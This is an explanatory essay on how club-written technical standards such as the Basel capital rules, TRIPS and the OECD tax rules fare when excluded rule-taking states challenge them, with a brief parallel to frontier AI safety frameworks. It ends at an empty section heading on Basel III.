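# What happens to club-made technical standards when excluded states later challenge them

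## Club standards, rule-takers and the possible outcomes of a challenge

Small groups of governments first wrote many of the technical rules that govern banking, patents and corporate tax around the world, with little input from most of the states now subject to them. Hohl, Sison and colleagues (2018), in *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions*, surveyed 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules on bank capital, and found that all of them had adopted some version of those rules. In corporate tax, by contrast, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has led the rewriting of the rules since 2013, but governments are now also negotiating a rival convention at the United Nations. Its final texts are due in 2027, according to Bajpai (2026) in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*.

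The bank rules and the OECD's tax rules are both club standards. A club standard is a technical rule that a small group of states or firms (its founders) writes and that applies, formally or in practice, beyond that group. A rule-taker is a state under pressure to follow the standard although it had little or no part in writing it. Universalization is the extension of a club standard to most or all states, whether by treaty, wider membership or imitation.

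Political scientists also use the word "club" for international organisations themselves. In *Who Joins the Club*, Davis (2025) argues that states often keep entry rules vague on purpose so that existing members can choose whom to admit. She analysed more than 200 multilateral economic organisations and found that states with alliances or similar UN voting records were more likely to belong to the same ones. A club standard need not come from a club in Davis's sense, because a small group can write the standard within an organisation that is open to nearly everyone, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO).

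Frontier AI safety rules raise the same question, because a few companies and governments are writing both the frontier safety frameworks and the evaluation norms. In a frontier safety framework, a developer of the most capable AI models sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Evaluation norms are shared expectations about who tests models, how they test them, and how they report the results. Most states will use these models, or be affected by others' use of them, without having had a say in the frameworks or the norms.

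### Who wrote the rules, and whether they bind

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of large industrial economies, created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt failed. According to the Committee, its 1988 accord called for banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Risk-weighting counts a safer loan at less than its face value, so a bank needs $8 of capital behind a $100 loan at full weight and $4 behind one at half weight. Basel II (2004) and Basel III (from 2010) added much more, including liquidity rules and a leverage ratio, which measures capital against all of a bank's assets regardless of risk. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, but members,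 unlike non-members, commit to writing the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date and to undergoing reviews of how they have done it.

TRIPS, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, came out of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that also created the WTO. It sets minimum protection for seven kinds of intellectual property, including copyright, trademarks and patents. A patent must run for at least twenty years from filing. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes TRIPS as the first WTO agreement to require relatively detailed substantive norms in national legal systems. In *A Handbook on the WTO TRIPS Agreement*, Taubman, Wager and Watal trace its text to proposals from the European Communities, the United States, Switzerland and Japan, and a joint proposal from fourteen developing countries. TRIPS is legally binding.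 WTO members cannot pick and choose among the organisation's multilateral agreements, so the US Patent and Trademark Office, in *Trade-related aspects of IP rights*, calls membership a "package deal". The original members had transition periods that varied with their level of development. A government that believes another is in breach can bring a case under the WTO's dispute settlement system.

The OECD's recent tax work began in 2013 as a project against base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS), the practice by which multinationals book their profits where tax is low. OECD and G20 governments agreed on 15 Actions, then opened a wider body, the Inclusive Framework, to carry them out. In 2021, as Bajpai recounts, the more than 135 members of that body agreed a two-"pillar" deal. The first pillar reallocates some of the profits of the largest multinationals to the countries where they sell,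 and the second sets a global minimum tax of 15%. The deal is a political agreement, and its rules take legal effect only when a state writes them into its own law or into a tax treaty. In its *Keynote address to EU Tax Symposium* (2026), the OECD lists the minimum tax among its "common approaches", which means that a member of the Inclusive Framework may decline to adopt the tax but accepts that others will apply it. If a company pays 10% in one country, another country that applies the tax can collect the remaining five percentage points.

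Legal force is therefore a poor guide to how free a rule-taker is. Its outside option, meaning what it can do and what it would lose if it rejects the club's standard, matters more. A non-member that ignores Basel breaks no promise, but in research summarised in VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018), regulators in developing countries said they adopted the newer Basel rules partly to reassure foreign investors and the supervisors of countries where their banks hoped to expand. A state that cannot accept TRIPS has to forgo WTO membership. A low-tax country that stays out of the minimum tax may keep its tax rate but still lose the revenue.

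### Three kinds of exclusion

Before 2009, supervisors from Brazil, China and India had no seat on the Basel Committee, which decides by consensus among its members. Exclusion from membership is the easiest kind of exclusion to observe, because it can be checked against the list of members. In March 2009 the Basel Committee (2009) invited seven countries, including those three, and in June it invited the remaining G20 countries along with Hong Kong and Singapore. It now draws its members from 28 jurisdictions, so most of the world's states are still outside. The Committee consults non-members through a standing group, admits some of them to its working bodies as observers, and publishes draft standards for comment, normally for 90 days. An observer can influence a text but cannot block it. There is no fixed threshold for membership. The Charter commits the Committee only to give "due regard"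 to how much a candidate's banks matter for international financial stability, which leaves existing members a good deal of the discretion that Davis describes.

TRIPS is a case of exclusion from drafting, which can happen even to states that take part in the negotiations. From 1986 until April 1989 the negotiators argued over whether they had a mandate to write general rules on intellectual property. Developing countries held that the mandate covered only counterfeit goods and anti-competitive practices, but ministers decided otherwise. Developing countries still had some part in the drafting. Fourteen of them, including Argentina, Brazil, China, India and Nigeria, tabled their own text, and the chairman of the negotiating group drew on all the submissions when he compiled a composite draft in June 1990. The argument that they were excluded rests more on the terms of the bargain than on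 their access to the negotiations. Governments made TRIPS part of a "single undertaking", so a country that disliked it could reject it only by rejecting the whole of the new trade organisation. Arthur Dunkel, who headed the WTO's predecessor, released a draft in December 1991, and Taubman and colleagues count only two changes to its TRIPS provisions before the final version of 1993, so a state that had not got what it wanted by the end of 1991 was unlikely to get it later.

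In tax, the complaint is about agenda-setting. The OECD and the G20 chose the problems and agreed the 15 Actions before other states could join. When Guatemala became the 148th member of the Inclusive Framework in December 2025, OECD's *Guatemala joins the Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2025) described it as taking part "on an equal footing". That fairly describes Guatemala's standing in future meetings, but the package it joined was about ten years old. Defenders of the OECD can point out that the 2021 deal came after the Inclusive Framework had opened, and that its many developing-country members agreed to the deal. Bajpai reports critics' reply that poorer countries still had less influence than rich ones over rules that directly affect their revenue. In November 2026, Claver Gatete, who heads the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, asked for a part in developing future tax standards and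 reviewing how states carry them out, as well as in negotiating the UN convention. The turn to the United Nations is an example of forum shifting, or moving a dispute to another international body where the mover has more votes or a friendlier mandate. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–19 November 2025* (2025) records that every UN member state may take part in the talks.

These distinctions matter because they suggest different remedies. A club can answer a complaint about membership by adding seats, without changing the standard. New seats do little for a state that objects to a text already in force. They do somewhat more for a state that wants to shape the agenda, but only for future rules. The complaints often overlap, since a state that asks for a seat usually has a rule in mind that it wants to change.

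### Five outcomes and how to recognise them

A challenge begins when a group of rule-takers puts on record a demand to change, replace or escape a standard. Challenges have five main outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Survived intact | The founders keep the content, and rule-takers apply all the main parts | The text and its official reading are the same as before the challenge; most rule-takers have every main part in national law; evidence of conduct agrees with the law |
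| Survived through selective adoption | The text stands, but rule-takers take up some parts and leave out others, usually the costly or complex ones | A part-by-part count finds wide take-up of some parts and little of others, and no rival text is in force |
| Renegotiated | The founders accept a change in the content or official reading to meet the challengers' demands | The body responsible for the standard issues a dated amendment, waiver or interpretation that grants something the challengers had asked for in writing |
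| Fragmented | Rival or incompatible rules coexist for the long term where the founders meant one standard to hold | Two sets of rules are in force for the same activity, a group of states applies each, and compliance with one does not amount to compliance with the other |
| Abandoned | Founders and rule-takers alike stop applying the standard | Most founders have repealed or suspended it, and no large group of other states still applies it |

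The tests are harder to apply than the table suggests. Intact survival is the easiest outcome to overstate because of mock compliance, in which a government writes the standard into domestic rules while banks, firms or officials carry on as before. Counting laws does not detect this, so the test has to include evidence of conduct, such as inspection results, penalties or court cases. The Basel Committee's monitoring programme checks whether its members have adopted each standard on time and whether their domestic rules match the agreed text. Regulators outside the Committee do not undergo those reviews, so the evidence for most rule-takers comes largely from surveys in which regulators report on themselves. This makes mock compliance hardest to detect in the countries where it is most important to check for it.

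Selective adoption is hard to distinguish from flexibility that the founders intended. The Basel standards are for "internationally active" banks, and Hohl and colleagues note that the Committee has deliberately never defined that term. A country whose banks are all small and local can give them simpler rules without departing from the standard. Similarly, a developing country that used its full transition period under TRIPS was not departing from the agreement. Leaving out part of a standard counts as selective adoption only where the standard was meant to cover the case, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about whether it was.

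A revision that follows a challenge may not have been caused by it, because clubs also revise their standards for their own reasons. A revision therefore counts as renegotiation only if it matches a written demand. Admitting new members does not meet this test by itself, since it changes who will write the next rule, not the current one. The Committee's enlargement in 2009 was a step towards universalization, but whether it also led to renegotiation depends on what the new members then obtained.

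Standards fragment only when two rival treaties are in force and a company cannot satisfy both by following the stricter one. A rival draft is not enough, however many governments support it. The UN tax convention has not reached the point of fragmentation. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) presents the August 2026 round as a procedural gain that left the OECD's authority unresolved.

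Likewise, one founder's withdrawal does not amount to abandonment of a standard. Founder withdrawal means that a founder stops applying its own standard through delay, dilution or exemption, and clubs can tolerate some of it. The final elements of Basel III were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee reported that by the end of September 2025 most but not all of its member jurisdictions had published their rules for those elements. Delay on that scale weakens a standard but falls well short of abandonment.

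Timing complicates all five tests. The 1988 accord gave the Committee's own members more than four years to comply, so any judgment about rule-takers would have to wait at least that long.

Different parts of a standard can also have different outcomes. All 100 jurisdictions in the 2018 survey had some form of the risk-weighted capital rule, but only 16 had adopted the simpler Basel leverage ratio. In tax, the OECD counted 172 members of its forum on transparency in March 2026, against 148 in the Inclusive Framework, so not all states that share information about taxpayers have signed up to the work on profit shifting. An overall verdict on "Basel" or "the OECD rules" can hide these differences, so the tests work better on one part at a time. TRIPS covers seven kinds of right, and governments can reopen the terms for patents on medicines while leaving trademarks unchanged.

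## Theories of why outsiders accept or resist rules they did not write

What happens to a standard when it is challenged depends partly on why rule-takers adopted it. A state that copied a rule to reassure foreign investors has different reasons for giving it up than a state that accepted the rule to avoid a penalty. Political scientists have several explanations for adoption, which lead to different predictions about what happens when rule-takers object.

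### Market size

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, traces the spread of financial rules to the size of the market whose regulators move first. In the late 1990s that market was the United States, which had nearly half the world's stock market value. About 85% of foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar. American regulators could make a new rule for domestic reasons and keep it regardless of what other countries did, because they had more to lose by changing the rule than by trying to change policies elsewhere.

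How the rule spreads depends on whether other regulators gain by copying it, and on how much their response harms the dominant centre. Regulators gain by copying when banks from lightly regulated countries look risky to the banks they deal with. In other cases, such as economic sanctions, states gain by diverging, because each state that joins raises the profits of those that keep trading. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

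| | Others' response could seriously harm the centre | Others' response does the centre little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Markets spread the rule, and an international body explains it and gives technical help | Markets spread the rule with little international organisation |
| **Others gain by diverging** | The centre applies political pressure, often through a body that monitors and punishes | The rule does not spread, and the centre has no reason to mind |

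Simmons puts bank capital in the top left cell. She quotes the governor of Australia's central bank, who said in 1995 that countries outside the Group of Ten felt market pressure to follow its capital rules because their banks might otherwise seem inferior. Low-tax states fit the bottom row, because every country that raises its corporate tax makes a low rate elsewhere more attractive. The global minimum tax moves them towards the top row, because other states can collect the tax that a low-tax state forgoes.

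Adopting a rule in this way does not mean consenting to it. Simmons notes that smaller financial centres may have preferred the dominant centre never to have changed its rule. She still expects little organised resistance, and thinks opposing coalitions are highly unlikely to build their own institutions because they would struggle to act together and would disagree about who should gain. Her theory therefore predicts that a standard will survive. It also suggests that states will adopt most fully the parts that foreign investors can see.

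The political scientist Daniel Drezner extends the argument to two dominant markets. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2007), which summarises his book *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. He measures power largely by market size, so in 2007 only the United States and the European Union qualified as great powers. When those two agree but poorer states object, the great powers write the rules in a club and press the others to follow. When the two disagree, rival standards result, as with genetically modified crops, where the rest of the world split between American and European rules. Bach (2007), in a review of the book, describes a further possibility, which Drezner calls "sham standards", where the rules are too vague to enforce.

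On this view, outsiders can affect where the great powers negotiate but have little effect on what they decide. Drezner concedes that the health exception to TRIPS may not fit, since activists and developing countries appeared to win it against the great powers' wishes, but he argues that the United States later narrowed the exception through bilateral trade deals. In the same issue of Cato Unbound, Ann Florini, a scholar of global governance, responds that the campaign changed how drug companies behaved, regardless of the formal rules. Bach objects that Drezner had few cases and that the two-power world he describes had existed for only twenty or thirty years. The theory is also hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any concession to a change in what the great powers wanted.

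China's growth since then matters for this theory because, according to Bach, Drezner expected agreement to become harder as China and India joined the great powers. In a follow-up essay for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner predicted that more great powers would lead to more new forums and more forum shopping, although competition might push each organisation to perform better.

### Joining at a loss

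Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, uses the idea of "go-it-alone power" to explain why a government would freely join an arrangement that leaves it worse off than before. Some states can gain by cooperating among themselves even if others stay out. By doing so, they can remove the old status quo from "the set of feasible alternatives", as Gruber (2009) puts it in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*. A state left outside then has to choose between joining and exclusion, and joining may be the smaller loss.

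Gruber's main example is the North American Free Trade Agreement. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments intensely disliked the arrangement but joined without anyone bullying them, because they feared that their neighbours would go ahead without them. This differs from coercion because a founder with go-it-alone power only has to proceed, whereas one that threatens an outsider may have to harm itself to carry out the threat.

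Gruber's theory predicts that losers will stay in and win few concessions, since most founders would still benefit from the institution if the losers left. It is less clear what happens when the founders need the outsiders. The founders of TRIPS had little to gain from a patent agreement among themselves, because they wanted developing countries to change their laws. Their power came from tying the agreement to WTO membership, which those countries could not easily do without. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join such institutions, but rejects his explanation of why the institutions have multiplied and grown stronger.

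### Exit, voice and a change of forum

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an unsatisfactory organisation can leave, which he called exit, or press for change, which he called voice. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, use his point that a credible prospect of exit can make voice more effective. Drezner uses another of his points, that groups which cannot leave put more effort into voice. Together, these claims imply that a state with no alternative may obtain the least even if it complains the most.

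Dissatisfied states can also partly leave a body by taking an issue to another one with a friendlier mandate or voting rules, which is known as forum shifting. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer uses the term "regime shifting" for cases where states also use the second body to try to change the first body's rules or weaken its authority. Founders can use this strategy too. Morse and Keohane recount that rich countries moved intellectual property into trade negotiations after developing countries resisted stronger patent rules in the UN's specialised agency, where each state had one vote.

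Morse and Keohane use the term "contested multilateralism" for both regime shifting and the creation of new rival bodies. In their account, a coalition that cannot change a rule from inside needs an outside option, and without one the rule stands. A coalition that has one can normally expect concessions if the founders believe it will use the option and no veto player blocks the change. Otherwise, the coalition may turn to the rival body.

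One of their cases shows how much credibility matters. The UN Security Council kept a list of suspected terrorist associates whose assets every state had to freeze, and those listed had little means of contesting it. Denmark proposed an ombudsperson in 2005, but few people at the UN expected the Council to agree. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied the sanctions to Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi national, and in December 2009 the Council created the office. In 2011, after a second European ruling against the sanctions, the Council went further. It had previously removed a name only if all its members agreed, but from then on it would remove any name the ombudsperson recommended removing unless all members agreed to keep it. By 2013 the process had led to 26 removals and three refusals.

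The Kadi case is better evidence about courts and rich states than about poor states. The Court could stop EU members from applying the sanctions, and few rule-takers have an ally with that power. Morse and Keohane acknowledge that rich countries made up the challenging coalitions in all the cases they chose, but do not think this is a general rule. They expect coalitions of weak states to mount mostly symbolic challenges, which may still damage an institution's legitimacy over time. In 1976, for example, the UN General Assembly condemned the International Monetary Fund's loans to apartheid South Africa. The resolution could not stop the loans, but Morse and Keohane think it may have contributed to the restrictions imposed years later.

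Faude and Parizek (2020), in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, argue that building a rival body is persuasive because it is expensive. An existing institution's founders cannot observe how determined challengers are, and challengers have reason to exaggerate, so negotiations can stall even when both sides would prefer a deal. A coalition that pays to set up a rival shows that it is serious, and also that it still wants international rules of some kind. Cooperation suffers at first, but bargaining may restart. Their examples are China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a competitor to the World Bank, and the move of rules on genetically modified organisms from the WTO to the UN's biodiversity convention. They present the two cases as a check on the theory's plausibility rather than a test of it.

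Davis finds that clubs prefer to admit states with which they are politically aligned. If so, a larger membership may be weak evidence of whether a challenge succeeded, because a club could admit friendly states, keep its critics out and leave the standard unchanged.

### A small model of the choice

A simple model helps show how these explanations fit together. Let *A* be the value of the market access a state gains by adopting a standard in full, *C* the cost of complying, and *O* the value of the state's outside option. The state prefers full adoption to refusal if *A* − *C* > *O*.

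Most rule-takers have a third choice, which is to adopt only part of the standard. Suppose this gives a state half the access for a fifth of the cost, because outside observers notice the main parts and the parts it skips are the expensive ones. Partial adoption is then worth 0.5*A* − 0.2*C*. The state picks whichever of the three choices is worth most.

A rival forum offers allies and legal cover for refusal but no new market, so it adds 5 units to each state's outside option. A rival supplier, such as a lender or drug maker that does not insist on the standard, replaces half of the access the club withholds, which adds 0.5*A* to the value of refusal and 0.25*A* to the value of partial adoption. All the numbers below are invented. Each cell in the last three columns gives the values of full adoption, partial adoption and refusal, in that order, with the state's choice in bold.

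| Invented state | *A* | *C* | *O* | At the start | With a rival forum | With a rival supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial hub | 100 | 40 | 10 | **60** / 42 / 10 | **60** / 42 / 15 | 60 / **67** / 60 |
| Mid-sized exporter | 60 | 40 | 15 | 20 / **22** / 15 | 20 / **22** / 20 | 20 / 37 / **45** |
| Poor state with a small regulator | 40 | 60 | 5 | −20 / **8** / 5 | −20 / 8 / **10** | −20 / 18 / **25** |

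The rival forum changes only the poor state's choice, because that state was gaining little from partial adoption. The exporter still adopts in part, but its gain over refusing falls from 7 units to 2. The hub still adopts in full because it would lose too much access otherwise. The rival supplier changes all three states' choices. The hub drops from full to partial adoption because it can now replace some of the access it loses by doing so, and the other two refuse the standard altogether.

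Founders can respond by lowering compliance costs. They would have to cut the poor state's cost from 60 to just under 50 to bring it back to partial adoption after the rival forum appears. They would have to cut the exporter's cost from 40 to below 15 to win full adoption after the rival supplier appears. Whether such concessions are worth making depends on how much refusal harms the founders, which is the second of Simmons's conditions.

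The example also fits Gruber's argument. Suppose the exporter's position was worth 35 units before the founders wrote the standard. Its best choice at the start of the example is to adopt part of the standard, which is worth 22 units, even though this leaves it 13 units worse off than before the standard existed.

The model treats each state separately, although a rival forum is worth more when more states use it. If the poor state's arrival made the forum worth another 3 units to the exporter, refusal would be worth 23 and the exporter would leave too. The model also assumes that partial adoption brings a fixed share of access, but that share depends on how well foreign investors and regulators can observe what a state does. If mock compliance let the hub keep 80% of its access at a fifth of the cost, the hub would get 72 units from it and 60 from full adoption, so it would prefer mock compliance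 even without a rival forum.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories overlap, and more than one may be right about a given standard. They can still be distinguished, because a different finding would count against each.

| Explanation | Expected result of a challenge | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Market pull (Simmons) | The standard survives, with pressure from the centre where refusal pays | States with no foreign business at stake, and under no pressure, adopt just as widely |
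| Great-power agreement (Drezner's essay) | The standard survives while the largest markets agree, and fragments when they split | Outsiders win a lasting change that all the largest markets oppose |
| Go-it-alone power (Gruber) | Losers stay in and win little | Losers win large concessions from founders that did not need them |
| Contested multilateralism (Morse and Keohane) | Renegotiation if the threat is credible and nobody vetoes it, and possibly a rival body if not | Founders make concessions to a coalition that had nowhere else to go |
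| Costly signals (Faude and Parizek) | A rival body disrupts cooperation, then makes accommodation possible | Founders concede as readily to challengers that have paid no cost |
| Political affinity (Davis) | The club admits friendly states and keeps its text | The club admits its sharpest critics ahead of its allies |

Scholars disagree about whether admitting challengers strengthens a standard or dilutes it. Gruber (1999), in *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance*, gives a reason to expect strengthening: shared institutions can reduce the losses of those an arrangement hurts, which leaves them less reason to subvert it later. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that alternatives to the major powers must play a larger role even if the aim is only to preserve the existing order. Drezner's theory supports the opposite view. In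 his account, the great powers wrote financial rules in clubs because strict standards would have been costly for developing countries, and those countries could hold up decisions in larger bodies. Simmons similarly cites George Downs and David Rocke's argument that excluding some states from an agreement can be reasonable when enforcement is costly and their compliance is uncertain.

Researchers could test whether admitting new members dilutes or strengthens a standard by comparing its text before and after the club expanded, and by measuring how fully the new members applied it. Dilution would show up as lower minimums or wider national discretion. Strengthening would show up as better compliance by new members after they joined, relative to similar states that stayed outside. The comparison has to include the years before admission, because a club may choose states that were going to comply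 anyway. Both effects could occur together, leaving a looser rule that more states follow. The Basel Committee's 2009 enlargement is a difficult test because it came during a financial crisis that gave regulators reason to tighten the rules regardless of who the members were.

The theories also differ on whether unfairness alone leads states to challenge a rule, or whether they do so only when they have a better alternative. In Faude and Parizek's account, states that gain less than others demand change. For Simmons and Gruber, states can lose outright and still comply, because the alternatives are worse. In the model, resentment at an unfair rule would lower the value of adopting any part of it. If it lowered that value by more than 7 units, the exporter would refuse the standard at the start, even though its outside option had not improved.

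Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a challenge. Making a written demand takes little effort, so unfairness could easily explain why states do it. Using a rival body takes more effort and requires that one exist. Comparing states that lose about equally from a standard but have different alternatives would help to separate the explanations. If only those with good alternatives make demands, unfairness alone does not explain the demands. Timing is simpler to check. Demands that came years before any rival forum or supplier would be evidence that unfairness can start a challenge, even if the founders gave way only after a rival appeared.

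## Banking: how the Basel rules spread and the Committee widened

By 1991 Algeria, Hong Kong, Singapore and the Group of 24, which represents developing countries at the IMF and the World Bank, had complained about the Basel Committee's 1988 accord. They objected to a rule that made it cheaper for banks to lend to OECD members than to most other countries. They had no rival body to turn to, so Gruber's theory, like Morse and Keohane's, would predict that they won very little.

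### How the 1988 accord worked

The Committee's members at first met to exchange information and had no plan to harmonise their rules, as Drach (2018) showed from central bank archives in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*. The debt crisis of 1982, when Mexico and other developing countries could not repay foreign banks, changed this. In 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, pressed the Committee to work on bringing its members' capital rules closer together. Japan, France and Germany opposed the exercise.

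American and British regulators wanted a common rule because they thought banks held too little capital and did not want to handicap their own banks by raising requirements alone. They worried most about Japanese banks, which operated with less capital and could therefore lend more cheaply. The Basel Committee's history describes the same two aims more neutrally, as stopping the erosion of capital standards and removing "a source of competitive inequality".

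In their *Agreed Proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities*, the Bank of England and the three federal agencies that supervise American banks (the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC) then set out a joint scheme that they hoped other countries would follow. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power, since the United States and Britain, two of the largest banking centres, were ready to proceed without the rest. The Committee issued its own draft in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988.

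Under the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), a bank works out its minimum capital in four steps. It sorts its assets into five categories weighted at 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. It converts promises such as guarantees into equivalent loan amounts. It multiplies each amount by its weight and adds up the results. Finally, it takes 8% of the total. At least half of this minimum must be shareholders' equity and published reserves. The table applies these steps to an invented bank.

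| Item | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | $200m | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to OECD banks | $100m | 20% | $20m |
| Home mortgages | $100m | 50% | $50m |
| Loans to companies | $100m | 100% | $100m |
| Guarantee of a company's debt | $30m | 100% | $30m |
| **Total** | | | **$200m** |

The bank needs $16 million of capital, only 3.2% of its $500 million in assets. If it swapped its government bonds for company loans, it would need $32 million. The weights therefore matter as much as the 8% figure, and most of the later disputes were about them.

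### Why OECD membership became the test

The accord gave a zero weight to loans to the central governments of OECD members. It gave the same weight to loans to the central governments of countries with special lending arrangements under the IMF's General Arrangements to Borrow, which in practice added Saudi Arabia. Loans to any other government got a zero weight only if they were in that government's own currency and the bank had funded them in that currency. Foreign-currency loans to these other governments carried a 100% weight.

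Suppose a bank lent $100 million to Turkey, an OECD member, and the same amount to Brazil, which was outside the group:

- Turkey: $100 million × 0% × 8% = no capital
- Brazil: $100 million × 100% × 8% = $8 million of capital

If capital cost the bank ten percentage points a year more than deposits, the Brazilian loan would cost it an extra $800,000 a year, or 0.8% of the amount lent. The difference did not depend on either country's repayment record, and Turkey had itself rescheduled foreign debts not long before. Similarly, a $100 million loan to a bank for more than a year required $1.6 million of capital if the borrower was an OECD bank and $8 million if it was not.

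The US–UK scheme had no such test and ignored the risk that a country would run short of foreign currency, so a long-term dollar loan to France would have carried the same full risk weight as one to Brazil. The Committee's December 1987 draft offered two ways to account for that risk: separating domestic borrowers from all foreign ones, or naming a group of creditworthy countries.

The Committee's archives, which are open up to 1997, suggest that European integration was the deciding factor in which countries received favourable capital treatment. The European Community, to which seven of the Group of Ten countries belonged, had committed itself to treating loans to any member state's government or banks alike. If the rules had distinguished only between domestic and foreign debt, a German bank would have needed no capital against Italian government debt but would have needed it against American,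 Canadian or Japanese debt. Committee members outside the Community did not want their governments and banks treated less favourably, so they needed a group wide enough to include them. The members considered combining the Community and the Group of Ten before settling on the OECD, whose members had the features they associated with creditworthiness. The archives do not show why they chose the wider group.

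Banks also wanted a named group of countries. The Basel Committee reported in a press note of July 1988, *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, that every Group of Ten banking association had asked for a "clearly defined, albeit arbitrary" distinction between countries. The Committee had also sent its draft to supervisors outside the Group of Ten, and it made one allowance for them, a 20% risk weight on loans of up to a year to banks anywhere. It said publicly that this would protect the short-term interbank market, but an internal paper shows that it also hoped to reduce political objections. The distinction between countries therefore looks more like a settlement among the founders than a plan to penalise poor countries, although it did make lending to them more expensive.

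In principle, the rule gave governments a financial reason to join the OECD. Mexico joined in May 1994, and the OECD was preparing to admit others. American regulators explained in the Federal Register's *Capital; Capital Adequacy Guidelines* (1995) that this expansion had raised the question of whether new members qualified for the lower weights. The Basel Committee decided that they did, but its *Amendment to the Capital Accord of July 1988* (1994) excluded any country from the favoured group for five years if it rescheduled its government's foreign debt.

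There is little direct evidence that the lower weights led any government to apply for OECD membership. OECD members had better access to foreign capital in these years, but they differed from other countries in many other ways. National statistics usually record foreign holders of government debt only as "foreign", so it is hard to isolate lending by banks. The Committee did not begin studying the effects of its rules until 1999. American regulators described the OECD's admission process as lengthy, so membership was also a slow way to obtain cheaper loans.

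### How the accord spread

The founders always intended outsiders to adopt the accord. The Committee sent it to supervisors worldwide to encourage its use for banks with significant international business. Since 1979 it had organised conferences for supervisors from about a hundred countries, and it had helped set up regional groups of supervisors, including one for offshore financial centres. At a January 1988 meeting, the Dutch delegate called the conferences "an ideal opportunity" to win endorsement from countries outside the Group of Ten, according to minutes that Drach quotes. The next conference took place in Tokyo that October.

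Many governments copied the 8% ratio, hoping for safer and more competitive banks. According to the IMF paper *Non-G-10 Countries and the Basle Capital Rules*, the effort failed in most cases. A capital ratio protects depositors only if banks value their loans honestly and supervisors can check the figures. Basel's early spread is therefore better evidence of the standard's prestige than of its effects.

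### Basel II and the objections to it

Basel II, finalised in 2004, replaced the OECD test with credit ratings. It also required banks to hold capital against operational risks such as fraud, and added requirements for supervisory review and public disclosure. The 1999 draft gave a weight of zero to governments rated AA− or better, 20% to those in the A range, 50% to those in the BBB range, 100% to those rated BB or B and those with no rating, and 150% to those rated lower. *The Basel Proposals*, from the trade publication GlobalCapital, listed some of the winners and losers. The table shows what the change would have meant for a $100 million foreign-currency loan.

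| Government | Rating at the time | Capital under the 1988 accord | Capital under the 1999 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | BB | $0 | $8m |
| South Korea | BBB− | $0 | $4m |
| Greece | BBB | $0 | $4m |
| Czech Republic | A− | $0 | $1.6m |
| Chile | A− | $8m | $1.6m |
| Hong Kong | A | $8m | $1.6m |

Hong Kong had complained about the OECD test and stood to gain from its removal, but a poor country without a rating gained nothing because its risk weight stayed at 100%. The complaints may have had little to do with the change. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 and needed an IMF rescue a year later, which gave the founders their own reason to distrust membership as a sign of creditworthiness.

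Governments in the founding countries kept much of their advantage. *Banking regulation and sovereign default risk* reports that the United States still gives its federal bonds a zero weight, and that EU banks may use a zero weight for the debt of every EU member state. An official of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, has argued that regulators of large banks should end zero weights for government debt.

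Critics of Basel II made three main objections on behalf of developing countries. The first was that its simpler version relied on credit ratings, which most borrowers in those countries did not have. Jones, Beck and Knaack (2018) point out in *Room to Manoeuvre* that many countries outside the Committee have no national rating agency, and that the global agencies rate only the largest companies there. Without ratings, a bank has to treat strong and weak companies alike, which defeats the purpose of the change.

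Critics also objected that Basel II favoured large banks. With a supervisor's approval, a bank could use its own estimates of the risk of its loans to calculate how much capital it needed. Building the models is expensive, so the option suited banks that could spread the cost over many loans. A low estimate of risk then reduced the capital they needed. Jones and colleagues warn that supervisors in developing countries, who often lose staff to better-paid jobs in banks, would struggle to check the models. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, cites Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, who compared the Basel I sum, which a clerk could do on the back of an envelope, with the more than 200 million calculations a large bank might need under Basel II.

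The remaining objection was that lending to poor countries would become more expensive. At a 150% weight, a $100 million loan needs $12 million of capital, up from $8 million under the 1988 accord. Capital requirements would also rise whenever a rating agency downgraded a country, which tends to happen when the country most needs to borrow. It was uncertain how much borrowing costs would rise, because banks often hold more capital than the minimum and already charge risky borrowers more.

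The Committee made limited concessions. In the 2004 text, it let supervisors use country risk scores from export credit agencies where commercial ratings were missing, and it acknowledged that Basel II might not be the first priority for countries outside the Group of Ten. It has also said that countries can comply with its Core Principles, a more basic set of supervisory standards, without adopting Basel II or III. These concessions made it easier for countries to leave out the parts that critics disliked, but ratings and internal models remained in the text.

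### The 2009 enlargement and Basel III

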